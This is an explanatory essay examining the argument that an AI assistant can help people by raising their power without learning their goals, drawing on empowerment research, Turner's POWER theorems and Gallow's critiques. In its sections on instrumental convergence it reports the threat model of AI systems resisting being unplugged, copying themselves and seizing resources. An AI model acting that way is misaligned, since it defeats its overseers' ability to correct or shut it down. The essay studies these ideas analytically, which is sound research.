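# The argument that raising human power serves whatever humans want

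## What is the argument for raising human power, and where does it come from?

Alignment research is the branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems act as people would want. Much of it assumes that a system must first find out what people want. In an assistance game, a standard model of this kind, the AI system starts out unsure of a person's goals and learns about them through interaction. Some researchers instead propose a goal-agnostic assistant, which makes no estimate of the goals of the person it helps. It would try to raise people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and let them decide how to use it.

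The case for building one runs in four steps.

1. Power helps with most final goals, that is, with most of the things someone might want for their own sake.
2. Nobody knows reliably what a given person wants, still less what that person will want later.
3. So raising a person's power serves that person, whatever the person turns out to want.
4. So an AI system can help people without learning their values.

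Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives some support to the pessimism about knowing what people want. They point out that human preferences change, that predictions of them stay uncertain, and that they are "non-identifiable", meaning that different preferences can produce the same behaviour, so watching someone may never show which preferences they have.

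The argument's weak point is its move from "most final goals" to "whatever the person turns out to want." If nobody can tell which goal a person has, a means that helps with most goals is a good bet. But it may not help with that person's particular goal, and its usefulness for other goals would then be of no benefit to them.

### Terms, and four claims that look alike

Suppose Nadia is in a railway station on a free Saturday morning. She is the agent, the one who chooses. A state is a full description of the world at a moment, including which town she is in, the time and the contents of her wallet. Her actions are the moves available in that state, such as boarding a train or sitting down to eat. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible state. A reward function gives each state a number for how well it serves a goal. If her goal is to be at the seaside, the simplest reward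 function gives 1 to every state in which she is there and 0 to all the others. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later outcomes count. At 0.5 per hour, arriving in three hours counts an eighth as much as arriving now. At 0.99, it counts 97 per cent as much. The closer the factor is to 1, the longer Nadia's horizon, and the more reason she has to accept a delay for something better.

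Now suppose she has an app that handles her bookings but has no information about what she wants. She could want any of ten things: a visit to one of nine towns, or lunch at the station restaurant, for which she has a voucher.

If the app puts a free day pass in Nadia's wallet and takes nothing away, each of the ten goals is at least as easy to reach as before. Here more power helps *every* goal. If the app trades her lunch voucher for the pass, nine goals become easier and one becomes harder, so the trade helps *most* goals. Whether it helps goals *on average* also depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. Suppose the trains are so full that the pass raises her chance of reaching each town only from 50 to 55 per cent, while her chance of lunch drops from 100 per cent to zero. Nine of the ten goals become easier, but the average chance across all ten falls from 55 to 49.5 per cent. That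 average treats the ten goals as equally likely, and a different goal distribution (the set of weights on the possible goals) would give a different answer. If Nadia's *actual* goal is lunch, the trade leaves her worse off, even though it makes the other nine goals easier.

Of the four claims, only the one about every goal automatically applies to the person's own goal, and only if that goal was on the list. Writers on the subject often switch between the four claims, sometimes within a page. The following sections test each claim separately.

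### The warning about machines

AI researchers first raised the premise that power helps with most goals as a reason for alarm. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm. He argued that advanced systems of any design will have certain drives, or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a March 2008 talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also copy itself onto other machines and try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help "for almost all goals".

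Omohundro later condensed the reasoning further in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). If your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better chess, then you should try to get more resources. This is hard to dispute, partly because it applies only if more resources do help, and it leaves that factual question open.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some things make an agent more likely to reach its goal for "a wide range of final goals" and in many kinds of situation, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is the plainest example, because an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, even if it cares only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom also gives the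 human example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone feels a drive to do, but which keeps people out of trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want to do.

Bostrom's thesis covers "a wide range" of cases, and his paper lists exceptions. For instance, an agent normally has reason to keep its final goals, but it may do better to change them if that wins a trading partner's trust. Bostrom wanted to use the thesis for prediction, because it lets people foresee some of what a very intelligent machine would do even if they know almost nothing about its final goals.

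The thesis is still disputed, but mainly over a part that the case for raising human power doesn't need. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's sentence into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad's main target is a stronger claim, that such agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds the leading arguments for it inadequate. These include the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues, who measure power as an average over possible goals and call it POWER.

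The argument for a goal-agnostic assistant needs only Goal Realization, because the assistant pursues the power and the person only has to benefit from it. Thorstad's main illustration is still a problem for this argument. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Since people have many goals at once, a helper that raises someone's power at the expense of other things they care about may give them a gain they would have turned down.

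### From a drive to a service

Separate work at the University of Hertfordshire had already reached much the same idea, though not out of alarm. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) sought to replace the hand-made scoring rules that determine which situations an artificial system prefers. They began with biology. Death is poor feedback for a small population, so they supposed that living things also follow some general, immediate signal of whether a situation is good to be in. Sugar keeps a bacterium alive long enough to move elsewhere and reproduce, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. They proposed that the common element is having more options and more control.

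Klyubin and colleagues' example from games is Othello, where strategy improved greatly once players discovered mobility, the number of moves open to a player in a position. They say that a player with more moves is better off "on the average" and should seek mobility if everything else is equal.

Empowerment, the measure introduced in the paper, is the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into the future state of the world as registered by the agent's own sensors. An agent with no control over what it senses has zero empowerment. The measure does not depend on what the agent might use its control for. In the paper's example, a creature in a pitch-dark world that can produce a flash and see it would keep both the flash and its eyes under this measure, whether or not flashing was otherwise useful to it. The paper is about an agent's control over its own surroundings, not about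 helping others.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) extended the idea from an agent's own empowerment to someone else's. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to keep people from harm, obey them and protect itself, but nobody knows how to define a word like "harm" precisely enough for a robot to compute. In place of the law against harm, Salge and Polani have the robot choose actions that keep the human's empowerment high.

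In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam bars a person's way. The beam cannot hurt the robot, which can block it with its body. They calculated the person's empowerment for each position the robot could take. It was highest when the robot stood in the beam and opened the path. It was low when the robot stood right beside the person and got in the way, and when the robot was far away, its exact position made no difference. Blocking the beam raised the person's empowerment only when the person was near enough to walk through. So the robot has a reason to act as a considerate companion would, even though the calculation does not include whether the person wants to get past.

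They do not offer the result as a complete account of ethical behaviour. The robot's behaviour depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Environmental laws restrict what people may do now in order to prevent damage later, and a robot with a short horizon would register only the restriction. It also depends heavily on which human senses the designer includes in the model, since these determine which human abilities the robot will protect. Even so, they suggest that a main reason people build robots is to increase their own options, and they quote the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices."

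### Cannell's proposal

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), posted on the forum LessWrong, combined the two lines of thought. Bostrom had used convergence to predict what agents with unknown final goals would do, and Cannell uses it to work out how to help such agents. If power helps with nearly every goal, he argues, then safe AI "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values" and only has to empower us.

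Cannell's second reason for leaving values out is that the human values that differ most from empowerment are also the ones most likely to drift as people and their culture change, so a machine that locked in today's version of them could do great damage. One commenter under the essay agreed that these values drift but saw that as a reason to include them, because they affect what kind of future people end up with and people care a good deal about how they drift.

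The core of the essay is a list of four statements, of which Cannell says at least one must be true:

1. In realistic environments, different goals do not in fact converge on empowerment.
2. A rough estimate of empowerment is no use as a built-in motive for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's or broader.
3. AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
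4. The difference between altruistic and selfish AGI comes down to whose empowerment the system maximises.

Cannell then argues for the last by elimination. Cannell considers convergence close to obvious, and says its failure would be good news in another way (presumably because the fear of power-seeking machines rests on it). If goals do converge, a rough estimate of where they converge ought to be useful. And a capable system needs a model of the world, which will contain the system itself and the agents around it. This leaves two nearly identical machines, one selfish and one altruistic. Each predicts possible futures, locates an agent in them (itself if selfish, us if altruistic) and scores the futures by that agent's empowerment.

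Another commenter correctly replied that all four statements could be false at once, and that nothing in the essay shows otherwise. Even if goals converge, empowerment is a useful motive, and AGI can model other agents extremely well, it does not follow that an altruistic machine is one that maximises other people's empowerment. That depends on whether those people would want more power from it, and convergence across most goals does not settle this for any particular person. The elimination therefore ends in a statement that already contains the conclusion.

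Cannell also argues that nearly every technical objection to a machine that empowers humans applies equally to a machine that empowers itself, a kind of machine that people who worry about AI take seriously. This parity argument is somewhat persuasive as a point about engineering. One reader doubted that an AGI would have a robust concept of empowerment, because the reader had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to maximally empower a pet turtle. Cannell could answer that the measure of empowerment would be the system's core objective, whether for itself or for others, rather than a concept it learned. But the argument doesn't show that the beneficiary would be better off, because a selfish machine has no beneficiary whose wishes might differ from its own.

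Cannell argues that with a long enough planning horizon, the best plans for almost all reasonable utility functions (rankings of outcomes by how much an agent values them) converge on one path, which empowerment tracks. This is a reply to the worry raised by Goodhart's law, that a stand-in measure tends to stop matching the real goal once someone optimises it hard. On Cannell's view, empowerment comes "close to the median of all egocentric utility functions", where egocentric means defined from the agent's own standpoint. In the discussion under the essay, Cannell restates the claim without proving it: as the discount factor approaches 1, planning for power and planning for a person's true values select approximately the same futures, for a wide class of values.

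Cannell gives no order in which to line utility functions up, so "median" can only be a figure of speech. The median shoe size is closer to everybody's feet, taken together, than any other single size, but most people cannot wear it comfortably. Similarly, being in the middle offers some reassurance about the average over goals, but it supports a conclusion about one person's goal only if the spread around the middle is small, and only the convergence of long-range plans could make it small. A related argument in the comments is also limited to the average. Cannell says that errors in forecasting people's changing values compound until the honest forecast is spread as widely as possible over utility functions, and that maximising empowerment then amounts to serving that whole spread.

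The essay describes empowerment as "instrumental to all terminal values" in one place but as convergent for "nearly all final goals" in another. In replies to commenters, Cannell limits the equivalence to "most agents", excludes people who want to die, and restricts the whole claim to the long-term part of what people want, which is why the title contains the word "almost".

### A hypothesis to explore

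Heitzig and Potham's 2025 proposal requires less, because the robot "neither knows nor forms beliefs about" the actual goals of the people around it and works with a broad set of possible goals instead. A goal is a set of states someone might want to bring about, such as all the states in which Nadia is at the seaside, and a person's power is roughly the number of such goals the person can effectively reach. The measure used by Klyubin and colleagues, by contrast, contains no goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) add that the set must be wide enough for every state of the world to fulfil at least one goal in it.

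A system of this kind still needs a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had each of the possible goals, but it doesn't need information about which goals a particular person has. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the possible goals from the general picture of human aims that language models have learned.

The 2026 paper presents the idea that such a system would be useful as well as safe as a "working hypothesis" to "start exploring". It calls for independent researchers to attack the whole approach, and it names the choice of possible goals as one place where a convenient but inaccurate model could enter. It also describes a middle course, in which the system begins with no view of anyone's goals and then shifts weight towards the ones a person's behaviour supports. Designers could set the pace of that learning. At zero the assistant is purely goal-agnostic,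 and at any higher pace, up to that of an ordinary assistant that tries to work out what its user wants, it is learning people's goals.

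## When do more options help every goal?

The free day pass in Nadia's wallet made none of her ten possible goals harder to reach. This is an example of dominance, the strongest support for a goal-agnostic assistant. A short proof shows that, under certain conditions, adding options makes no goal harder to reach.

Call the set of things a person can choose from a menu, and suppose that menu A contains everything on menu B and perhaps more. Take any goal, and let *u*(*x*) be a number for how well item *x* serves it. Let *b* be the item on menu B with the highest number. Since *b* is also on menu A, the best item on A must score at least as high as *b*. In symbols:

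if B ⊆ A, then max *u*(*x*) over A ≥ max *u*(*x*) over B.

The proof doesn't depend on which goal *u* stands for, so the result holds for every goal. It needs no goal distribution, because no goal is served worse by having more options, so there are no losses to weigh against gains. *Preference for Commitment* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides on behavioural economics, gives a version of this proof as the standard model's answer to whether more options are always better.

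Suppose Nadia has two job offers, one from a city hospital for £38,000 a year and one from a school near her parents for £31,000. She then gets a third from a research ship, which pays £45,000 and spends eight months of the year at sea. If she wants the highest salary, the new offer adds £7,000 a year. If she wants to live near her parents, she still takes the school job. The new offer matters only for goals that it serves better than both the others. An assistant that found it for her without asking what she wants would have done her no harm and possibly some good. If her wants might change before she has to decide, the extra offer is also a kind of insurance. The economist David Kreps analysed this preference for flexibility in 1979.

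Each step of the proof relies on a condition. *b* is on menu A only if the assistant has added options and removed none. Nadia ends up with the best item only if she picks well, and she gets its full value only if choosing doesn't leave her worse off. *b* has the same score on both menus only if the longer menu changes neither what she wants nor how other people behave. Real job offers can easily break these conditions. Nadia might spend a weekend comparing pension schemes, or her sister might ask why she turned down an extra £14,000 a year.

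### Effort and mistakes

In *Instrumental Divergence*, a decision-theoretic study of instrumental convergence, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes that choosing from a larger menu takes more deliberation, and that "it's not irrational to want to select from a curated list". If looking through the new items takes a fixed amount of effort, people whose favourite was already on the old menu are worse off, since they spend that effort and gain nothing. The loss is small for most choices, but it means that more options don't help every goal.

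It is less clear whether long menus also put people off choosing. In a 2000 study, Iyengar and Lepper found that shoppers at an expensive grocery bought more jam from a display of six kinds than from one of 24. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes a much larger experiment by Xiaoyang Long and colleagues in 2024. More than 1.6 million Alibaba customers who had asked about a product without buying it saw a follow-up message with that product at the top and up to three similar ones below. Sales were highest with two products and fell with three or four. But sales measure what the seller wants, and a customer who gave up may have avoided a purchase they would have regretted. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled earlier experiments and could not identify conditions under which a larger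 assortment reliably makes people less satisfied or less willing to choose. Later reviewers have disagreed about whether such conditions exist.

There is better evidence of harm from plain mistakes. Abaluck and Gruber (2022), in *When Less is More*, studied the health insurance choices of roughly 63,000 school employees a year in Oregon. Each school district could offer its staff at most four plans from a state list until the state lifted the cap in 2012. Fewer than half of the employees chose the plan that would cost them least, though many had only two to four to compare, and the average employee missed savings of more than $500. Lifting the cap cost them about another $150 each. On Abaluck and Gruber's account, this happened because the longer lists contained worse plans on average, and the rules of thumb that people use whatever the length of the list failed to screen them out. They also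 tested whether longer lists confused people, and rejected that explanation.

This is awkward for a goal-agnostic assistant, because shortening the menu helped the employees but took some knowledge of what they wanted. Abaluck and Gruber had found earlier that removing plans at random would not make people better off. The district officials did better than random, and the employees' tastes were similar enough that an official could judge a plan by its effect on the average employee. Heitzig and Potham's measure could account for some of this, since it counts the goals a person can effectively reach, but it would need an accurate model of people's mistakes.

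### Temptation

Extra options can also do harm by tempting people. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but knows that she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She may therefore choose a vegetarian restaurant, where she can't order one. Their model gives each dish two numbers: *u* for how good it is in her calm judgement, and *v* for how much it tempts her. At the table she picks the dish with the highest total of *u* and *v*, and the whole menu is worth

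U(A) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] over A − max *v*(*y*) over A.

The last term is the *v* of the most tempting dish available. If she eats that dish, the two *v* terms cancel and she is left with its *u*. If she resists it and eats another, she gets the other dish's *u* minus the difference between the two *v* terms, which represents the effort of self-control.

In Dean's example, salad has a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 0, fish has 2 and 1, and a burger has 1 and 4. A menu of salad alone is worth 4. If the restaurant adds the burger, the diner eats it, because its total of 5 beats the salad's 4, and the menu is worth 5 − 4 = 1. If the restaurant adds the fish instead, she still eats the salad, but the menu is worth 4 − 1 = 3 because she had to resist the fish. The longer menu leaves her worse off even though she picks the meal she calmly judges best.

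Older models, dating back to Robert Strotz in the 1950s, treat such a person as two selves with different preferences. Removing the burger then helps the morning self but hurts the lunchtime self, so it is never a clear gain. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has one stable set of preferences, and by her own standard she is better off without the burger. But their model assumes that two menus combined are never worse than the worse of the two. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Temptation–Driven Preferences*, object that this rules out plausible forms of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention that temptations might add up, making a combined menu worse than either of its parts.

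A defender of the assistant could reply that the ability to commit oneself is also an option, so the assistant should provide that too. This works for people who foresee their own temptations. But in another of Dean's examples, a dieter who underestimates how much the burger will tempt her signs a contract to pay $2 if she eats it. She eats it anyway and ends up worse off than if nobody had offered her the contract.

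### Other people

An extra option can hurt even someone who chooses without effort, mistakes or cravings, because other people respond to it. Schelling (1956) writes in *An Essay on Bargaining* that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", and imagines a buyer for whom a house is worth $20,000. A seller who knows this can hold out for a price close to it. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows that too, the agent gets the house for $16,000. A buyer without a board could make an enforceable bet to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes over $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to them, so the seller has good reason to believe that the buyer will refuse to pay it.

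If an assistant got the agent permission to spend up to $20,000, it would add options and remove none, but the agent would probably pay more. Limits don't always help negotiators, though. Schelling points out that a limit is useless unless the other side knows about it, and that there is no sale if both sides commit themselves to incompatible prices.

The philosopher David Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, takes up Schelling's point and assumes a chooser who never makes a mistake. If union members allow their leader to offer a pay cut, the management may refuse to settle without one. The leader must then accept the cut or call a strike, and even the better of these is worse than what the leader would have achieved without the option. Velleman also draws on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whose essay *Is more choice better than less?* (1988) first appeared in 1982. A night cashier in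 a convenience store is better off unable to open the safe, because robbers have more reason to target a cashier who can. A cashier who can open it would be right to do so at gunpoint, while still having good reason to wish they couldn't.

Dworkin argued that new options bring blame as well as pressure. Once I know I have a choice, he wrote, "my failure to choose now counts against me". Annegarn (2014), in *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, quotes this line and discusses his example of techniques for controlling a child's sex. Before such techniques existed, nobody could hold parents responsible for having a girl. Once they exist, relatives who want a boy can press parents to use them, and parents who refuse have to explain themselves. Annegarn expects the same of genetic enhancement, where parents who decline it might have to justify the decision for the rest of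 the child's life.

Velleman argues that asking people whether they want an option often does the same harm as giving it to them, so the assistant may not avoid the problem by asking first. If a dinner invitation would put you in an awkward position, being asked whether you would like one usually would too.

### Where dominance stops

According to Velleman, the dinner invitation takes away an outcome you had before. Until it came, you could be absent without having refused to go, but now you must either go or refuse. Dworkin gives a similar example. If the law lets people work on the Sabbath, nobody can rest that day any more with the assurance that everyone else is resting too.

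One could protect the dominance proof by describing options so finely that refusing an invitation and never receiving one count as different options. The invitation would then not be a pure addition, so the proof would not apply to it. The proof would still be true, but it would seldom be useful, because very few changes to anyone's life would count as pure additions.

Gallow makes a related objection to the claim that power is always worth having. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then more of it is never a disadvantage, by definition. Gallow accepts this but calls it uninteresting. Cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are worth having in the same sense, but nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will seek them. The truism therefore doesn't support the prediction Gallow is criticizing, that such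 machines will seek power. It is slightly more useful to someone designing an assistant, who wants to know which added abilities can't hurt the user. But as Gallow also notes, what counts as a cost depends on a person's ends, so an assistant that doesn't know those ends can't be sure which abilities are cost-free.

Often the assistant must openly give up one thing to get another, as Nadia's app did when it traded her lunch voucher for the pass. Suppose the assistant can put her forward for two new posts, one on the ship and one at a museum, but only if it turns down the school. Her menu then grows from two options, {school, hospital}, to three, {hospital, ship, museum}.

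There are 24 ways to rank the four jobs. Nadia gains in the 12 where the ship or the museum comes first, and loses in the six where the school comes first. The change makes no difference to her in the other six, where the hospital comes first. If the assistant gave up the school for more new jobs, she would lose in a smaller share of rankings, but that share would never reach zero. Even with 98 new jobs, the school would still come first in one ranking in a hundred.

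Gallow proves more generally that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. This applies even when one act only adds options, if desires can be about which options are available as well as which one is chosen. For example, someone might wish they had never received an invitation, even though they could decline it.

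The assistant could ask Nadia before turning down the school. She would then in effect be choosing among all four jobs, and dominance would hold again, apart from any inconvenience of being asked. But an assistant that handles hundreds of small matters for someone can't ask about every one. When it makes a trade like this without asking, it can't claim that the trade helps her whatever she wants. It has to argue that the trade serves most goals better, or serves goals better on average, which requires some way to count or weight them.

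## What do the theorems about most goals prove?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supplied a way to average over goals and a way to count them. They wanted to know whether a highly capable machine would usually seek power whatever its goal, or whether people who expect this are projecting human ambitions onto software. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, seeking power is the best course for most goals. Their proofs don't assume that the agent is a machine, so a defender of the goal-agnostic assistant can use the same theorems.

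The theorems start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves step by step from state to state, with the rewards removed. This leaves a map of where each action leads. One can then add any reward function and work out the best policy for it.

### An average over goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and POWER is their way of putting a number on it. For a reward function *R*, let *V*(*s*) be the largest total reward that any policy can collect from state *s* onwards, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor γ. The average of *V*(*s*) over a goal distribution would be a simple measure of power, but it has two faults. It includes the reward for *s* itself, where the agent already is, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. So they subtract the reward for *s* and rescale the rest:

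POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Suppose Nadia gets off her train at a village she can never leave. If the village has a reward of *r*, she collects γ*r* at the next step, γ²*r* at the one after, and so on, for a total of γ*r*/(1 − γ). The rescaling turns this back into *r*. Let the goal distribution give each place a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The average of *r* is then 1/2, so the village has a POWER of 1/2.

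Suppose instead that she gets off at a town with a bus to one other place, and she can stay in either for good. She then gets the higher of two random rewards. The chance that both fall below a number *x* is *x*², so the higher one averages 2/3. Turner and colleagues give the same figures: 1/2 for a dead end and 2/3 for a state with two lasting options.

With *n* lasting options the average is *n*/(*n* + 1), so three options give 3/4 and nine give 9/10. A second option adds 1/6, but a tenth adds less than 1/100. An option adds less if it doesn't last. If the bus always brought Nadia straight back, so that she could be in the other place only on alternate steps, the town's POWER would be about 0.58 over a long horizon instead of 0.67.

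All these figures assume a particular goal distribution, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution". If the distribution puts all its weight on the single goal of being in the village, the village has the highest possible POWER and the town has none. An assistant that used this distribution would strand Nadia in the village and count it as an increase in her power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed another way to express the idea that a dead end offers less.

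### Counting reshuffled goals

Their solution is to take any reward function and list every version of it made by reshuffling which states get which rewards, a list called the orbit. They then compare two states, such as the town and the village, and count how many versions give the town more POWER and how many give it less. They liken this to a vote. The town has more POWER "for most" reward functions if, whichever one they start from, the town gets at least as many votes as the village.

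The town gets at least as many votes as the village. In any version where the village has a higher reward than both of the places Nadia can reach from the town, swapping the village's reward with the town's produces another version. The town now has the highest of the three rewards, and so it has more POWER. This matches every vote for the village with a vote for the town. No two votes for the village are matched with the same vote for the town, because reversing the swap leads back to only one version.

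The town also has more POWER in some versions that have no matching version where the village has more. If the highest reward is at the far end of the bus route, the swap leaves it there, and the town has more POWER both before and after. Three different rewards can be arranged in six ways, and the town has more POWER in four of them.

The swap works here because one of Nadia's possible futures in the town, staying put, has the same shape as her only future in the village. Turner and colleagues prove the general result for any pair of states where the futures available from one include a copy of those available from the other. They admit that few environments have such exact symmetries. The condition is easier to meet when an agent's horizon is so long that only its average reward per step matters, because then only the places where it can end up have to match.

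The paper applies the long-horizon version to Pac-Man. It keeps the maze and the ghosts but lets any reward function replace the score. In its example, a ghost will kill Pac-Man if he goes left, and the "game over" screen then stays forever. If he goes another way, he can reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Going left is therefore a mistake under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

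*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reduces the game to three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. Assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible order gives the whole orbit, which has six members and fits in a small table.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
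| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

Turner and colleagues stress that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions. For an individual goal, this means that power serves at least half of the goals in its orbit, which may not include the goal itself. If Nadia's goal is to live in the village, the theorem holds for her goal's orbit, but the town is still no use to her.

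Turner and colleagues also say in a footnote that they count every reshuffled version of a goal equally, although some may be more likely than others to occur in practice. At the end of the paper, they note that designers usually try to write a good reward function, so an arbitrary one is a poor guide to what a real system will have. An arbitrary goal is also a poor guide to what people want, since their goals may be unlike most of the reshuffled ones.

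According to another footnote, the vote compares two states at a time, and different versions may make up the majority in each comparison. This matters for an assistant that makes many small trades. If each of two trades suits two thirds of someone's possible goals, both trades may suit as few as one third of them.

Turner and colleagues also show that a step can raise POWER and still be the wrong choice for most goals. In one small environment, going north leaves the agent three places it could end up, for a POWER of 3/4. Going north-east leaves only two of those three, for a POWER of 2/3. But going north is a detour to those two, so north-east is better whenever one of them has the highest reward, which happens two times in three when rewards are random. An assistant that always took the step with more POWER would go north, which is better on average but slightly worse for most goals.

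### How large is the majority?

"At least half" is a weak guarantee, and Turner and Tadepalli strengthened it. They proved that if one set of outcomes contains *n* separate copies of another, at least *n* times as many versions of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The original paper's main example has a dead end and three other places to settle, so avoiding the dead end is best for at least three quarters of the versions of any goal. Turner and colleagues had proved this only for at least half. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

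As in Nadia's job search, the share of goals that are set back can become very small, but the people who have those goals still lose just as much.

The size of the majority also depends on which goals are counted. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about exploring a temple, would leave the first room. They start with goals that can give any value to any final screen. Leaving is best for an enormous majority of these goals, because far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. Then they allow only goals that put a positive value on each of four kinds of item: keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains a key and the other three kinds are elsewhere, so the guaranteed majority for leaving falls to three to one, even though the game hasn't changed.

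They also dropped the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. They need only what they call retargetability: if a goal leads the agent to choose death, swapping the values of death and the cherry must lead it to choose survival. An agent that always picks death whatever its goal fails this test, but many other kinds of agent pass, including one that usually picks better outcomes but sometimes slips, and a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. The theorems also cover an agent that picks outcomes entirely at random and one that always picks the worst outcome available.

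This generality supports the prediction that machines will tend to avoid shutdown, but it makes the theorems less useful for showing that options are good for people. In the table above, an agent that always chose the outcome with the lowest value would also survive in four of the six versions, because the lowest value falls on one of the two fruits in those four. It survives because there are more ways to survive than to die, and it gets nothing good out of surviving. More options make things worse for such an agent: with random rewards between 0 and 1, the worse of two options averages 1/3, compared with 1/2 for a single option. An agent that picks at random averages 1/2 however many options it has. So the fact that most agents would end up in the larger set of outcomes is no evidence that they are better off there, because that depends on how well they choose.

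### Random desires

Gallow proved, as described earlier, that infinitely many desires favour each of two different acts, and also asks how the desires divide between them. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires nobody knows anything about, and represents those desires as a number for each complete way the world could go. The numbers are random, subject to three conditions. Every world has the same expected number, each number is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that expected value, and learning one world's number gives no clue to the others.

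Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as surviving or not surviving, or taking resources or leaving them. No act can be ruled out when there are more than two, either. Each of three acts has at least a one-in-four chance of being Sia's favourite, and each of four has at least a one-in-eight chance. Gallow assumes here that Sia may care about how an outcome comes about as well as about the outcome itself.

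Gallow does find three biases, meaning kinds of act that Sia is more likely to choose than others even though her desires are random.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result is worth whatever that result is worth to Sia, which may be a great deal or very little. An act that could lead to any of a hundred results is worth their average, which is usually middling and so seldom the best on a list of several. (Gallow's proof adds the assumption that the random numbers follow a bell curve.)

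In many simple decisions, Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. If she changes them, she will later choose by the new ones and may pick something she now likes less.

The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With five prizes in all, today's has only a one-in-five chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait.

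Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or resources as such, although it looks like support for the idea that power is useful whatever one wants. Suppose Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Sia is more likely to play, because only playing leads to further choices. Gallow adds that improving her own intelligence might leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what she would decide afterwards. If so, the bias towards certainty would make her less likely to do so.

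When Gallow posted the paper on a forum, one reader objected that its result compares pairs of acts, whereas instrumental convergence, when the acts are long plans, is a claim about whole classes of plans that share a first step. For example, an agent might be able to make a million small edits to the world, or to spend its first step on better technology and then make 999,999 larger edits. If its desires are random, one complete plan of the first kind is as likely to be better than one of the second kind as it is to be worse. But the best plan overall could still begin with the technology in almost every case, because the larger edits can reach so many more outcomes.

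This is a good objection, and Nadia's jobs show how both results can be true. The ship ranks above the school in exactly 12 of the 24 rankings, so neither job is favoured over the other. But a menu of three jobs contains her favourite in 18 rankings, while a menu with only the school contains it in six. An assistant chooses the menu and leaves the choice of job to her, so it has to compare classes of plans.

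The technology example is also very favourable to the argument, because the upgrade takes only one step out of a million. Gaining power in the real world often requires giving up more.

### Whether power is worth its price

Gallow's own example is that being a billionaire might help with many of Gallow's ends, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to Gallow than the money, and the attempt might fail. Power can be useful without being worth pursuing, which is the difference between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Gallow thinks arguments about AI often move from the claim that something is useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it, by using the vague phrase "will be incentivised".

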